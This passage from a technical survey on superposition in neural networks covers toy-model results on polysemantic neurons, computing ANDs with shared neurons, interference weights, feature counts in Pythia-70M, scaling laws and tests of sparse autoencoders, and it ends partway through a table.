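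| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of shared neurons followed the formula closely. Lecomte later commented that all the trained weights were zero or close to ±1. The features had therefore lined up with the neurons, so rotation cannot have caused the sharing.

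By this formula, adding neurons reduces accidental sharing but eliminates it only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. With four neurons per feature, about one feature in eight shares a neuron regardless of network size, which is one or two features out of ten but 125,000 out of a million. For the modular addition network, with ten features in 512 neurons, the expected number of shared neurons would be 0.04.

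The result depends heavily on the training data. A reader of the report pointed out that no two features ever occur on the same input, so sharing a neuron never hurts performance, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features sometimes occurred together and training lasted long enough. The response was that the assumption matters but is fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. Neither side had tested intermediate cases.

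The L1 penalty is another limitation, because few networks train with one. The published version reports that noise in the neurons can produce the same effect. Random starting weights and an incentive to concentrate each feature on one neuron therefore seem to matter more than the L1 penalty itself.

If such sharing is common in real networks, fixing it by widening them takes a lot of compute. The report's alternative, so far only a proposal, is to duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

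### The same width and loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, show how much training choices can matter when neurons are plentiful. They used 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features to 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover all 512. The network had twice as many neurons as features, though its input had eight features per dimension.

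The researchers tested each neuron's response to one feature at a time. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached nearly the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that came close to the threshold. Networks trained at low rates had many neurons that fired for a large fraction of the features.

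The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suppress weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1, so low that no neuron fired, and used a small weight decay on the biases to raise them gradually until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it wouldn't affect the final solution. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic even at low learning rates, with a loss comparable to before.

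A small group of polysemantic neurons remained, roughly one per input dimension (33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together these neurons mainly compute a linear correction to the output. Jermyn and colleagues could explain how the monosemantic networks work, including these leftover neurons, but could not work out the algorithm in the most polysemantic networks. Networks with the same task, width and loss can therefore differ greatly in readability.

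Wider networks did have more monosemantic neurons. The negative starting bias slightly worsened the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and improved it in networks with more than 512, where neurons outnumber features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. But the bias also made many neurons monosemantic in networks with fewer neurons than features, so spare neurons were not strictly necessary either.

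The crowded input eventually mattered more than the number of neurons. As the researchers made features more common, monosemantic neurons became rarer, and almost none were left once a typical input contained about twice as many active features as input dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, by contrast, denser features overlap less, because those networks could drop features to avoid interference. Here the fixed matrix had already mixed all 512 features, so the network had to deal with the resulting interference.

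Whether monosemantic and polysemantic networks reach the same loss also depends on the task. When the networks had to output each feature's absolute value, the monosemantic ones achieved a lower loss, but a negative starting bias no longer reliably produced monosemantic networks.

The loss function can also favour mixed neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes Anthropic researchers' attempt to build language models without superposition by allowing only one neuron to fire at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic. The paper explains this result using a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, so its average cross-entropy loss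 is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69.

This example has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would be zero. The example therefore shows that removing overlapping directions doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons, but it leaves open whether a network with spare neurons would still mix its features.

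### Other reasons why small networks might be readable

Small algorithmic networks differ from language models in other ways besides having spare room. They are much smaller, each learns a single task, and researchers know the exact rule behind the data. Many are also trained with weight decay.

Having only one task makes a network easier to read largely by reducing the number of features it needs. A network that only adds numbers doesn't need features for French or floppy ears. But having one task would help a little even if the remaining features overlapped, because a researcher would have fewer circuits to trace and would know what each is for.

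Weight decay also reduces the number of features, since it removes the memorised training pairs and leaves the few waves the rule needs. But ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which doesn't change under rotation. It therefore doesn't encourage the remaining features to line up with neurons.

Knowing the rule helps researchers find the network's features, though it doesn't reduce how many there are. They can generate every possible input, calculate any quantity they suspect the network uses, and check whether the activations contain it. This works even when features overlap, if the interference is small enough. In the compression experiments with compiled programs, researchers could see which variables shared dimensions because they already knew what the variables were. But the rule doesn't reveal the network's algorithm. For example, the network trained on addition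 modulo 113 uses waves, which aren't part of the definition of that operation.

Small size can also make a crowded network easier to read. With few enough neurons, a researcher can check every combination of active and inactive ones, as ARC did for its 10-parameter network. Having few layers probably helps more than having narrow ones, because later layers compound the effects of earlier ones. Narrower layers also leave less spare room, since the same features have fewer dimensions to share.

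Having one task, a known rule and very few parts is not always enough to make a network readable. ARC's 432-parameter network has all three, yet ARC could not fully explain it.

### A comparison that would separate them

A modular addition network differs from a language model in many ways besides spare room, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of spare room. A useful experiment would change one factor at a time, on a task whose features the experimenter has chosen.

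Jermyn and colleagues' absolute-value task would be a good starting point because it has an exact rule and 512 known, sparse features. In a roomy version, the network would receive all 512 values through a fixed random rotation, which would keep the feature directions perpendicular but prevent anyone from reading the values directly off the input coordinates. In a crowded version, one fixed matrix would compress the values into 64 dimensions and another would expand them back to 512, so that the trained parts of both networks have the same size. A layer of 2,048 neurons would be more than large enough for both versions, since computing an absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative.

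Two groups of researchers would then try to explain both networks. One group would know the rule and the list of features, and the other would have only the weights and unlabelled inputs. If spare room is the main reason for readability, both groups should do much better on the network with spare room. If knowing the rule matters most, the informed group should do well on both networks and the uninformed group badly on both.

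Further versions would test the remaining explanations:

| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all 512 features, or four rules for 128 features each | Number and frequency of features, width | A single task |
| Weight decay on or off, with a fixed training set | Task, width, training examples | Removal of memorised examples |
| One neuron layer or several | Task, features, total number of weights | Small depth |
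| Low or high learning rate, with several random starts | Task, width and, as nearly as possible, loss | Luck and training choices |

The crowded network would make more mistakes, so the experimenters should score an explanation by how well it predicts the network's actual outputs, including its errors. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as readable. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers call a unit monosemantic under several criteria, such as detecting one particular concept or having a short description, and that these don't always give the same result. Most neurons in the modular addition network have a short description, a formula with a single frequency, but none of them detects one particular number or sum.

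## What changes when a network must compute with overlapping features?

The toy models of overlapping features mostly store values and read them back, while a network that adds numbers also has to compute new ones. If computing takes more room than storing, the number of features a layer can hold is a poor guide to the number a working network can use.

### What storage needs

In this section, m is the number of features, k is the largest number active at once, and d is the number of dimensions or neurons. The width needed to store the features depends on the decoder, the procedure that reads them back.

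A linear decoder reads each feature with a fixed weighted sum. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) require the decoder's error to stay below a tolerance ε for every combination of up to k active features. In the worst case, all k contributions to the interference have the same sign, so each overlap between feature directions has to be below about ε/k. Overlaps between random directions in d dimensions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. A width on the order of k² log m is enough for m features. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions allows a much smaller width, even if the network stores a feature along one direction and reads it along another.

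A sparse decoder picks the list of feature values with the smallest total absolute value among those that could have produced the activations. With suitable directions, it recovers the features exactly from a width on the order of k log(m/k), as the survey by Shi and colleagues explains. But it has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, while a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum and apply a nonlinear function to it. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear decoder barely reduces the width needed if the decoder must work for every combination of active features. The code that stored two features as opposites in one number got below this limit only because it failed when both were active.

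Linear decoders also need less width if rare failures are allowed. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width on the order of k log m is then enough, because random contributions mostly cancel and their total grows with √k instead of k.

Suppose there are a million on-off features, ten of them are active, and the decoder's error must stay below 0.5. Vompa's formula gives about 1,500 dimensions for a 1% chance of failure. Keeping random directions far enough apart that the error stays below 0.5 for every combination of ten features takes about 26,000 dimensions. With 20 active features, the two figures rise to about 3,000 and 103,000.

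All these savings require k to be much smaller than m. In the modular addition network, all ten waves are active on nearly every input, so the network gets none of them.

### Half a trillion ANDs from one vector

The standard test of computation with overlapping features is the logical AND, which is 1 if two on-off features are both on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

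Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how wide a stored vector must be for a layer to read the AND of every pair of features from it. Each neuron adds the readouts of two features, which gives roughly 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many are on, and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give these widths (they are exact only in the limit of very large m and k):

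| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every AND correct on almost every input | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| Average number of wrong ANDs close to zero | 2,600 | 1,500 |

The second requirement is stricter because errors come in clusters. If interference makes an inactive feature look active, every AND that pairs it with an active feature can fail on the same input. False alarms also have many more chances to occur than misses, because about ten million pairs have exactly one active feature and only 45 have two. The best threshold is therefore above 1.5.

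The vector therefore needs to be only slightly wider than it would be for storage alone, even though a million features form half a trillion pairs. But in this calculation each AND has its own neuron, so the layer needs half a trillion neurons, and reducing that number is a separate problem.

### Sharing neurons at random

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute all pairwise ANDs with far fewer neurons than pairs. In this construction, each neuron has weight 1 on a random subset of the inputs and a bias of −1. It outputs zero if at most one of those inputs is on, and otherwise the number that are on, minus one. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both inputs.

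Take 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and connect each neuron to each input with probability 0.1. A typical pair shares 100 neurons. Suppose three inputs are on. The readout for a pair then has these average values:

| Inputs that are on | Correct AND | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.1 |
| One member and two others | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither member, three others | 0 | 0.03 |

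If both members of a pair are on, every shared neuron outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a shared neuron outputs a nonzero value only if it is also connected to at least one of the other active inputs, each of which has a 10% chance of being connected to it. If neither is on, the neuron must be connected to at least two other active inputs. Individual pairs vary around these averages because each has its own random set of shared neurons.

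A wider layer reduces the error. With 40,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.05, a pair still shares about 100 neurons, but coincidences are half as likely, so the error in the middle row falls to 0.1. The inputs must be sparse because each additional active input adds to the error.

This layer computes 499,500 ANDs with 10,000 neurons. Each neuron is connected to about 100 inputs and so takes part in nearly 5,000 ANDs. Unlike most neurons in the modular addition network, these don't fall into separate groups that a researcher could study one at a time.

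The number of neurons this construction needs grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of inputs. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer gets only imperfect readings of them, and the width Hänni and colleagues need grows roughly as √m.

These results describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the leading term for separate inputs, log₂⁸ m, is about 25 billion neurons for a million inputs. The formula also divides by ε², which multiplies this by 100 for an error of 0.1. The total exceeds the half trillion neurons needed to give every pair of inputs its own neuron, so the theorem does not establish a reduction in neurons at that size.

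### Errors over many layers

Small errors can grow when one layer's output becomes the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues therefore require each feature's readout to stay close to 0 or 1. A threshold that separates "on" from "off" is not enough, because the gap between them can be arbitrarily small. They prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold even when no following layer makes their AND separable.

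To stop errors from growing, they put an error-correction layer after each layer that computes. It rounds values near 0 down and values near 1 up, then encodes the cleaned features again. A network built this way needs twice as many layers as the logical circuit it imitates, and its width grows roughly as m^(2/3) for a circuit m features wide. It works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. As weak evidence that a real model does something similar, they mention that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, often leave its output almost unchanged.

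The rounding works because the features are either on or off. A wave takes many values between −1 and 1, and rounding it would destroy the information the modular addition network needs. Hänni and colleagues say their theory does not cover dense features or features with more than two values.

They also prove that one can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even though the layer was never trained to compute any of them. The readout adds the activations of the neurons on which the two inputs' weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. Finding an AND with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. The evidence that the modular addition network uses its waves is stronger, because removing them destroyed the network's performance.

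### The fewest neurons that can work

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies the limits of this kind of sharing. It considers a network with a fixed architecture, whose parameters determine which ordered list of ANDs from a given family it computes. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough information to specify any list in the family.

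There are 10,000 factorial ways to order 10,000 ANDs, so specifying the order alone takes about 118,000 bits. In general, m outputs require on the order of m log m bits, and therefore on the order of m log m parameters if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. In a network with a fixed number of layers, each with d² weights, the width d must be at least on the order of √(m log m).

For m = 10,000, this comes to about 92,000 parameters and 300 neurons, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit:

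| Task with 10,000 features | Width grows as | Value, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Store them, with only a few active | log m | 9 |
| Compute them, lower bound | √(m log m) | 300 |
| Compute them, Adler and Shavit's construction | √m log m | 920 |
| Compute them with one neuron each | m | 10,000 |

A layer can thus store exponentially more features than it can compute, at least for the tasks the bound covers. These tasks are ordered lists of pairwise ANDs, generalisations such as ANDs of more than two inputs, and permutations, where the network only reorders its input features. The bound holds when only one or two inputs are active, and also when the network may fail on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the relevant inputs. If the outputs may come in any order and errors are allowed, the bound falls to the order of m bits.

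The lower bound applies to whole families of tasks, and a single fixed task may need much less. Computing the ANDs of *all* pairs is a single fixed task, because nothing has to specify which pairs to use, so Hänni and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the bound. Their width grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For 142 inputs, which have 10,011 pairs, that square root is about 12, although the logarithmic factors and constants they leave out may be large.

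Modular addition is also a single fixed task with dense features, so the bound does not tell us how many neurons it needs. The bound does roughly indicate how much sparse computation a 512-neuron network could hold. Ignoring constants again, the limit is about 42,000 outputs of the kind Adler and Shavit study, while the modular addition network uses its 512 neurons for ten waves.

Adler and Shavit's construction depends on how many outputs each input affects. If an input affects few outputs (at most m^(1/4), or ten when m is 10,000), the network sends it to the set of neurons assigned to each of those outputs. These sets overlap only slightly. Later work by Adler and others found signs of the same routing in small networks trained on ANDs, so training can find at least part of such a solution.

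### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

It is harder to establish whether training produces computation in superposition more generally. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons that seemed to do it. The task was to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1.

The obvious strategy is to give 50 of the 100 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated the features roughly equally, which looked like evidence that 50 neurons were computing more than 50 functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and were unsure whether it was the same as computation in superposition.

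In a 2025 reply, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues traced the low loss to the setup's embedding and residual connection. The fixed random embedding turns the 100 features into a longer vector, which the residual connection carries around the neurons to the output. The embedding's directions are not exactly perpendicular, so reading a feature back from this vector also picks up a little of every other feature. The neurons have to correct for this, so their actual target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the corrections.

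Bhagat and colleagues trained simpler networks directly on this target and varied M. When M was zero, the networks did no better than the obvious strategy. Their advantage over that strategy grew as the entries of M got larger, peaked when the entries were typically about 0.03, and then shrank.

To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, the team trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing. Its loss immediately rose to the level of the obvious strategy or higher. The neurons' weights also lay mostly along the 50 eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, as would be expected if the neurons mainly handled the mixing.

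Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism remains unknown. Still, the experiments undermine the original evidence, since a lower total loss does not show that a network computes more ReLUs if part of the target isn't a ReLU. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of the all-pairs AND task, makes a related complaint about earlier toy models. Those models have hidden layers narrower than their inputs, so it is hard to tell whether they share neurons to compute more functions or only compress their inputs through a bottleneck.

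In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again computed half of the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to a higher power, it computed all 100 features about equally well. They tried exponents from 2.5 to 8, and the result was stable across ten random starts.

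The exponent in the loss can change which solution is better. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one output and none on another, or an error of 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, so squared error favours ignoring one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so a fourth-power loss favours accepting some error on both.

The network trained on fourth powers gives each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. To test this account, the researchers moved the activity that one feature produced to the neurons in another feature's code. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. They also rebuilt the network from the list of codes and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's code, one for neurons outside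 it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the original's.

This is a fairly convincing case of training leading to computation in superposition, although the outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be. The same group produced much of the evidence on both sides, since Heimersheim also supervised the 2025 reply. The question now is which tasks and losses produce such solutions. Nobody has shown that the loss used to train language models produces them in the same way.

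The result is also evidence that a network with overlapping features can be readable. This network has twice as many features as neurons, and every neuron is polysemantic, yet researchers explained most of what it does. Their task was considerably easier because they knew all 100 features and what the network should do with each, and because the network had only one layer of neurons.

### Connections that exist only because features overlap

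In larger networks, researchers have to work out how features in one layer affect features in another. If they know the feature directions, they can multiply these by the weights between the layers to get a connection strength for every pair of features. When features overlap, many of these connections are by-products of the overlap. Olah and colleagues call these by-products interference weights.

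Suppose a network passes five features through two dimensions and has to return each one unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to itself and none to the others. If the features' directions form a pentagon, each feature also has a connection of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two, so the network has 25 connections instead of the five it needs.

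Whether an interference weight matters depends on which features are active together, which the weights don't show. When one feature is active alone, the output ReLU and a negative bias cancel the interference, as in the earlier toy models. Someone who saw only these 25 numbers might miss this and conclude that each feature strongly suppresses two others.

A strong connection can link two features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues demonstrate this with two sets of 100 features, arranged so that no feature from one set ever appears with a feature from the other. The connections between the sets varied more widely than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. Training does not keep these connections small because they never affect the output.

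Nanda and colleagues could match the output weights of the modular addition network to a formula without first deciding which connections were real, because no other features shared the same neurons.

Discarding small weights does not reliably remove interference, because interference weights can be as large as real ones. Olah and colleagues built a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the network has to compute a random pattern of connections between features instead of returning each one unchanged. The sizes of the real and interference weights in this model overlap heavily. The same appears to be true in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where a feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) has some weak connections that make sense and others of similar size that do not.

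Another way to tell real weights from interference weights is to train a second network from a different random start. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. One can also delete each connection in turn and measure the loss. Deleting a real connection raises the loss, while deleting an interference weight barely changes it or lowers it.

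The computation needed for such tests grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry that they may eventually need to handle billions of features. They tried signs of a real connection that take less computation to check, such as how large the connection is, how often it has an effect, and how much it contributes on average. With some of these, they found most of the connections that matter for the loss in their toy model. They consider this result promising but preliminary.

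Even a correct list of real connections might not divide the network into separate circuits, because two circuits can share a weight. For example, if a network using the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂ has to double both features, it can multiply h by 2, and that single weight belongs to both circuits. Methods that split a network's weights into a sum of separate parts can't simply assign it to one of them.

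Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by explaining one input at a time. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on a particular input lead to the output, were designed largely for this reason. Inactive features contribute nothing, so most interference weights can be ignored. But the explanation covers only that input, whereas Nanda and colleagues explained how their network handles all 12,769 pairs.

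Olah and colleagues are inclined to think that analysing the real weights matters most for AI safety, but they are not fully convinced that interference weights can be ignored. Interference weights do affect the network's behaviour, and an unusual input could activate many features whose interference adds up. This is one proposed explanation for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues suggest that the possibility of explaining a whole model mechanistically may depend on whether researchers can safely ignore these weights.

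## How crowded are pretrained language models?

Spare dimensions can explain why small algorithmic networks are easier to read than language models only if language models lack them. Researchers often assume that language models do, but this is hard to test because nobody has a full list of a language model's features to compare with its number of dimensions. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from automatic feature counts in one small model and a study of how loss depends on width across many models.

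### A feature count for Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M is a language model with 70 million parameters, about 300 times as many as the modular addition network. It has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of effective features in this model the same way as in the compiled programs.

Bereska and colleagues ran the model on 20,000 short texts from the Pile, a large public collection. They used sparse autoencoders that another team had trained on the attention output, the neuron layer (MLP) output, and the residual stream in every layer. Each autoencoder has 32,768 directions, or 64 for every dimension.

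The number of effective features was highest in the neuron layers, lower in the residual stream, and lowest in attention. It rose in the early layers, peaked at MLP 1 (probably the second of six, since the layers are numbered from 0), fell through the middle of the model, and rose again before a final drop. Studies of intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a layer's activations, also find a peak in the early to middle layers of networks.

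The paper gives two different values for the peak. A figure caption puts MLP 1 at 10,000 effective features, "20× neurons", while the text puts it at 5,600:

| Quantity for MLP 1 | Number | Per output dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the autoencoder | 32,768 | 64 |
| Directions active at least once | 21,000 | 41 |
| Effective features, according to the caption | 10,000 | 20 |
| Effective features, according to the text | 5,600 | 11 |

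The paper does not explain why its caption gives 10,000 effective features and its text gives 5,600. The text also mentions a factor of 20, which matches the caption's count. The lower count may come from a different run of the analysis, but this is a guess. The ratio treats the 512 dimensions of the layer's output as neurons. The layer has 2,048 actual neurons, so it has about five effective features per neuron by the higher count and three by the lower.

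### Why the count is hard to compare with small networks

In the compiled programs, the number of effective features per dimension, ψ, never went clearly above 1. In MLP 1 of Pythia-70M, it is 11 or 20. Bereska and colleagues advise against comparing counts from autoencoders with different settings, so this gap is weaker evidence than it looks that language models are far more crowded. They trained autoencoders with 100 directions for the compiled programs, but for Pythia-70M they used someone else's, which have over 300 times as many.

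A larger dictionary of directions can raise the count by splitting features. For example, one direction for French text might become several, for French recipes, French news and so on. If an autoencoder splits every feature into s pieces that share its activity equally, the entropy rises by ln s, so the number of effective features is multiplied by s. A layer with one feature per dimension and no overlap would have a ψ of 20 if the autoencoder split each feature into 20 pieces. With 64 directions per dimension, the autoencoder has more than enough to do this.

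The researchers compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In small networks, the count leveled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough. They used only one dictionary size for Pythia-70M, so they could not check whether its count levels off too. Its count did stop rising after about 20,000 samples of text, but this tests whether they used enough text, not whether the dictionary splits features.

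Other errors can raise or lower the count. An autoencoder may learn directions that the model doesn't use in its computation, which inflates the count. It may also reconstruct the activations poorly, which can lower the count. The estimate also treats features as independent, although many features in language occur together.

Bereska and colleagues make a partial exception for the compiled programs, where they think the count may be meaningful in absolute terms. The count roughly matched the width at which those programs began to fail, a measurement that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. They have no such check for Pythia-70M.

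An earlier attempt to find features in the same model shows how much the count depends on the method. *tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small lm*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports more than 600 features in the neurons of layer 2, but its author expected a better autoencoder to learn 8,000 to 16,000. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so the post found about 0.3 features per neuron, and its author expected four to eight. The post examines a different part of the model from MLP 1's output, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the later count.

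### Two ways to be short of room

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, approach the question without autoencoders. Language models' loss is known to fall along a smooth curve close to a power law as the models get larger, and they ask whether overlapping features could produce this curve.

Their toy model is much like Elhage and colleagues', but with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. In one version, the probability that feature i is active is proportional to 1/i^α, where i is the feature's frequency rank and α sets how quickly the probability falls with rank. Word frequencies follow a similar law, with α close to 1.

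The researchers controlled how much the features overlapped, without changing the data or the network's width, by adding a term to training that either shrank the feature vectors, as weight decay does, or pulled each one towards length 1. With enough shrinking, a network with m dimensions stored only about m features. When the term pulled the vectors towards length 1 instead, the network stored nearly all the features. Overlap therefore depends on the training method as well as on the pressure to overlap.

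Liu and colleagues call the first outcome weak superposition. The network stores the most common features cleanly and leaves out the rest, so its loss is proportional to how often the omitted features occur. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, and features vastly outnumber the network's m dimensions, the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). If the frequencies do not follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

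In strong superposition, the network stores all the features and the loss comes from interference. The classical bound on the average squared overlap of d unit vectors in m dimensions is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is close to 1/m when d is much larger than m. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so it should be inversely proportional to the width m, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. In networks with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions.

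When common features are much more common than rare ones, the loss falls faster than 1/m. The exponent in the toy networks was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), a rule that the researchers observed but did not derive. Doubling the width would then reduce the loss by these amounts:

| | α = 1.2 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak superposition | 13% | 50% |
| Strong superposition | 50% | 75% |

### What the open models show

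Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the token's row in the language model head as the feature's direction. The language model head is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

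A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, while the residual stream has at most a few thousand dimensions. Every token had a row of substantial length, so the models represent all of them, and the researchers conclude that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy to fit a line.

They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text. They fitted the losses with a term proportional to a power of 1/m, plus a constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constant accounts for the uncertainty about the next word that remains however large the model is. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on Chinchilla, another series of language models.

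Both figures are close to the 1 that strong superposition predicts. Weak superposition fits much worse if tokens are the features. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If a model ignored all but the most common tokens, increasing its width from 512 to 1,024 would cut its loss by only about 15%.

If this account is right, making models wider reduces interference between features but does not eliminate it. Doubling the width halves the average squared overlap, but 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 dimensions to be perpendicular. At the same width, the toy networks with more superposition had a lower loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could encourage superposition so that smaller models match the performance of larger ones, which would leave the smaller models with even less spare room.

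### Are tokens the features?

The comparison with real models treats tokens as features, which is doubtful for the same reason as treating numbers as features in the modular addition network. By this standard, Gross and colleagues' transformers, which represent 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, would also be in strong superposition, even though two dimensions can be enough to copy ordered values. Tokens are also related to one another, so a model could build the directions for "cat" and "cats" from a smaller set of shared features.

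We can infer little about how a model arranges its features from the overlaps alone. For 50,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is about 0.00193, and randomly chosen directions average about 0.00195. We would therefore expect an average that falls as 1/m from the best possible packing, random directions, and many arrangements in between.

The fitted exponent also has other possible explanations. In weak superposition, the loss falls as 1/m if feature frequencies have an α of 2. Liu and colleagues rule this out for tokens, whose frequencies have an α of about 1, but they did not measure the frequencies of features inside the models. They also mention an earlier theory in which loss falls as 1/m because wider networks average out noise over more parameters. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

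Wider language models are usually deeper as well, so a fit across model sizes cannot isolate the effect of width, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that model designers roughly balance the loss due to limited width against the loss due to limited depth, which would make both fall at a similar rate, but they do not know how loss depends on depth. They also do not explain why language models would be in strong superposition when developers usually train them with weight decay, which suppressed superposition in the toy networks. One suggestion is that the usual loss for predicting tokens favours giving even rare tokens a direction of their own.

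Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the language model head but do not identify what makes the whole network's loss fall with size. They propose a stronger test of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when someone alters the width or the feature statistics.

The study establishes that tokens, if they count as features, meet both conditions for superposition pressure. There are many times more tokens than dimensions, and tokens are very sparse because only one comes next at each position. The modular addition network, with its ten waves, met neither condition. Researchers still have to rely on autoencoders for the features inside a language model.

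### Testing the autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right features when those features are known. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active at once. This is easier than training an autoencoder on a real language model, where nobody knows the correct number of directions or how many should be active at once.

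When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered almost none of them. A feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and one kind found only 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three kinds explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of directions to be active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, so the other three kinds failed for some other reason.

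In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Overlap helps a language model's rare features most, so an autoencoder with this weakness would miss much of what superposition is supposed to store.

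For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn much less. One version kept its directions fixed at random values and learned only when to activate them. Another could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third kept random rules for what activates each direction and learned the directions and the thresholds. The main experiments used the two-billion-parameter language model Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space.

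The restricted versions scored close to the ordinary ones on standard tests:

| Test | What it measures | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
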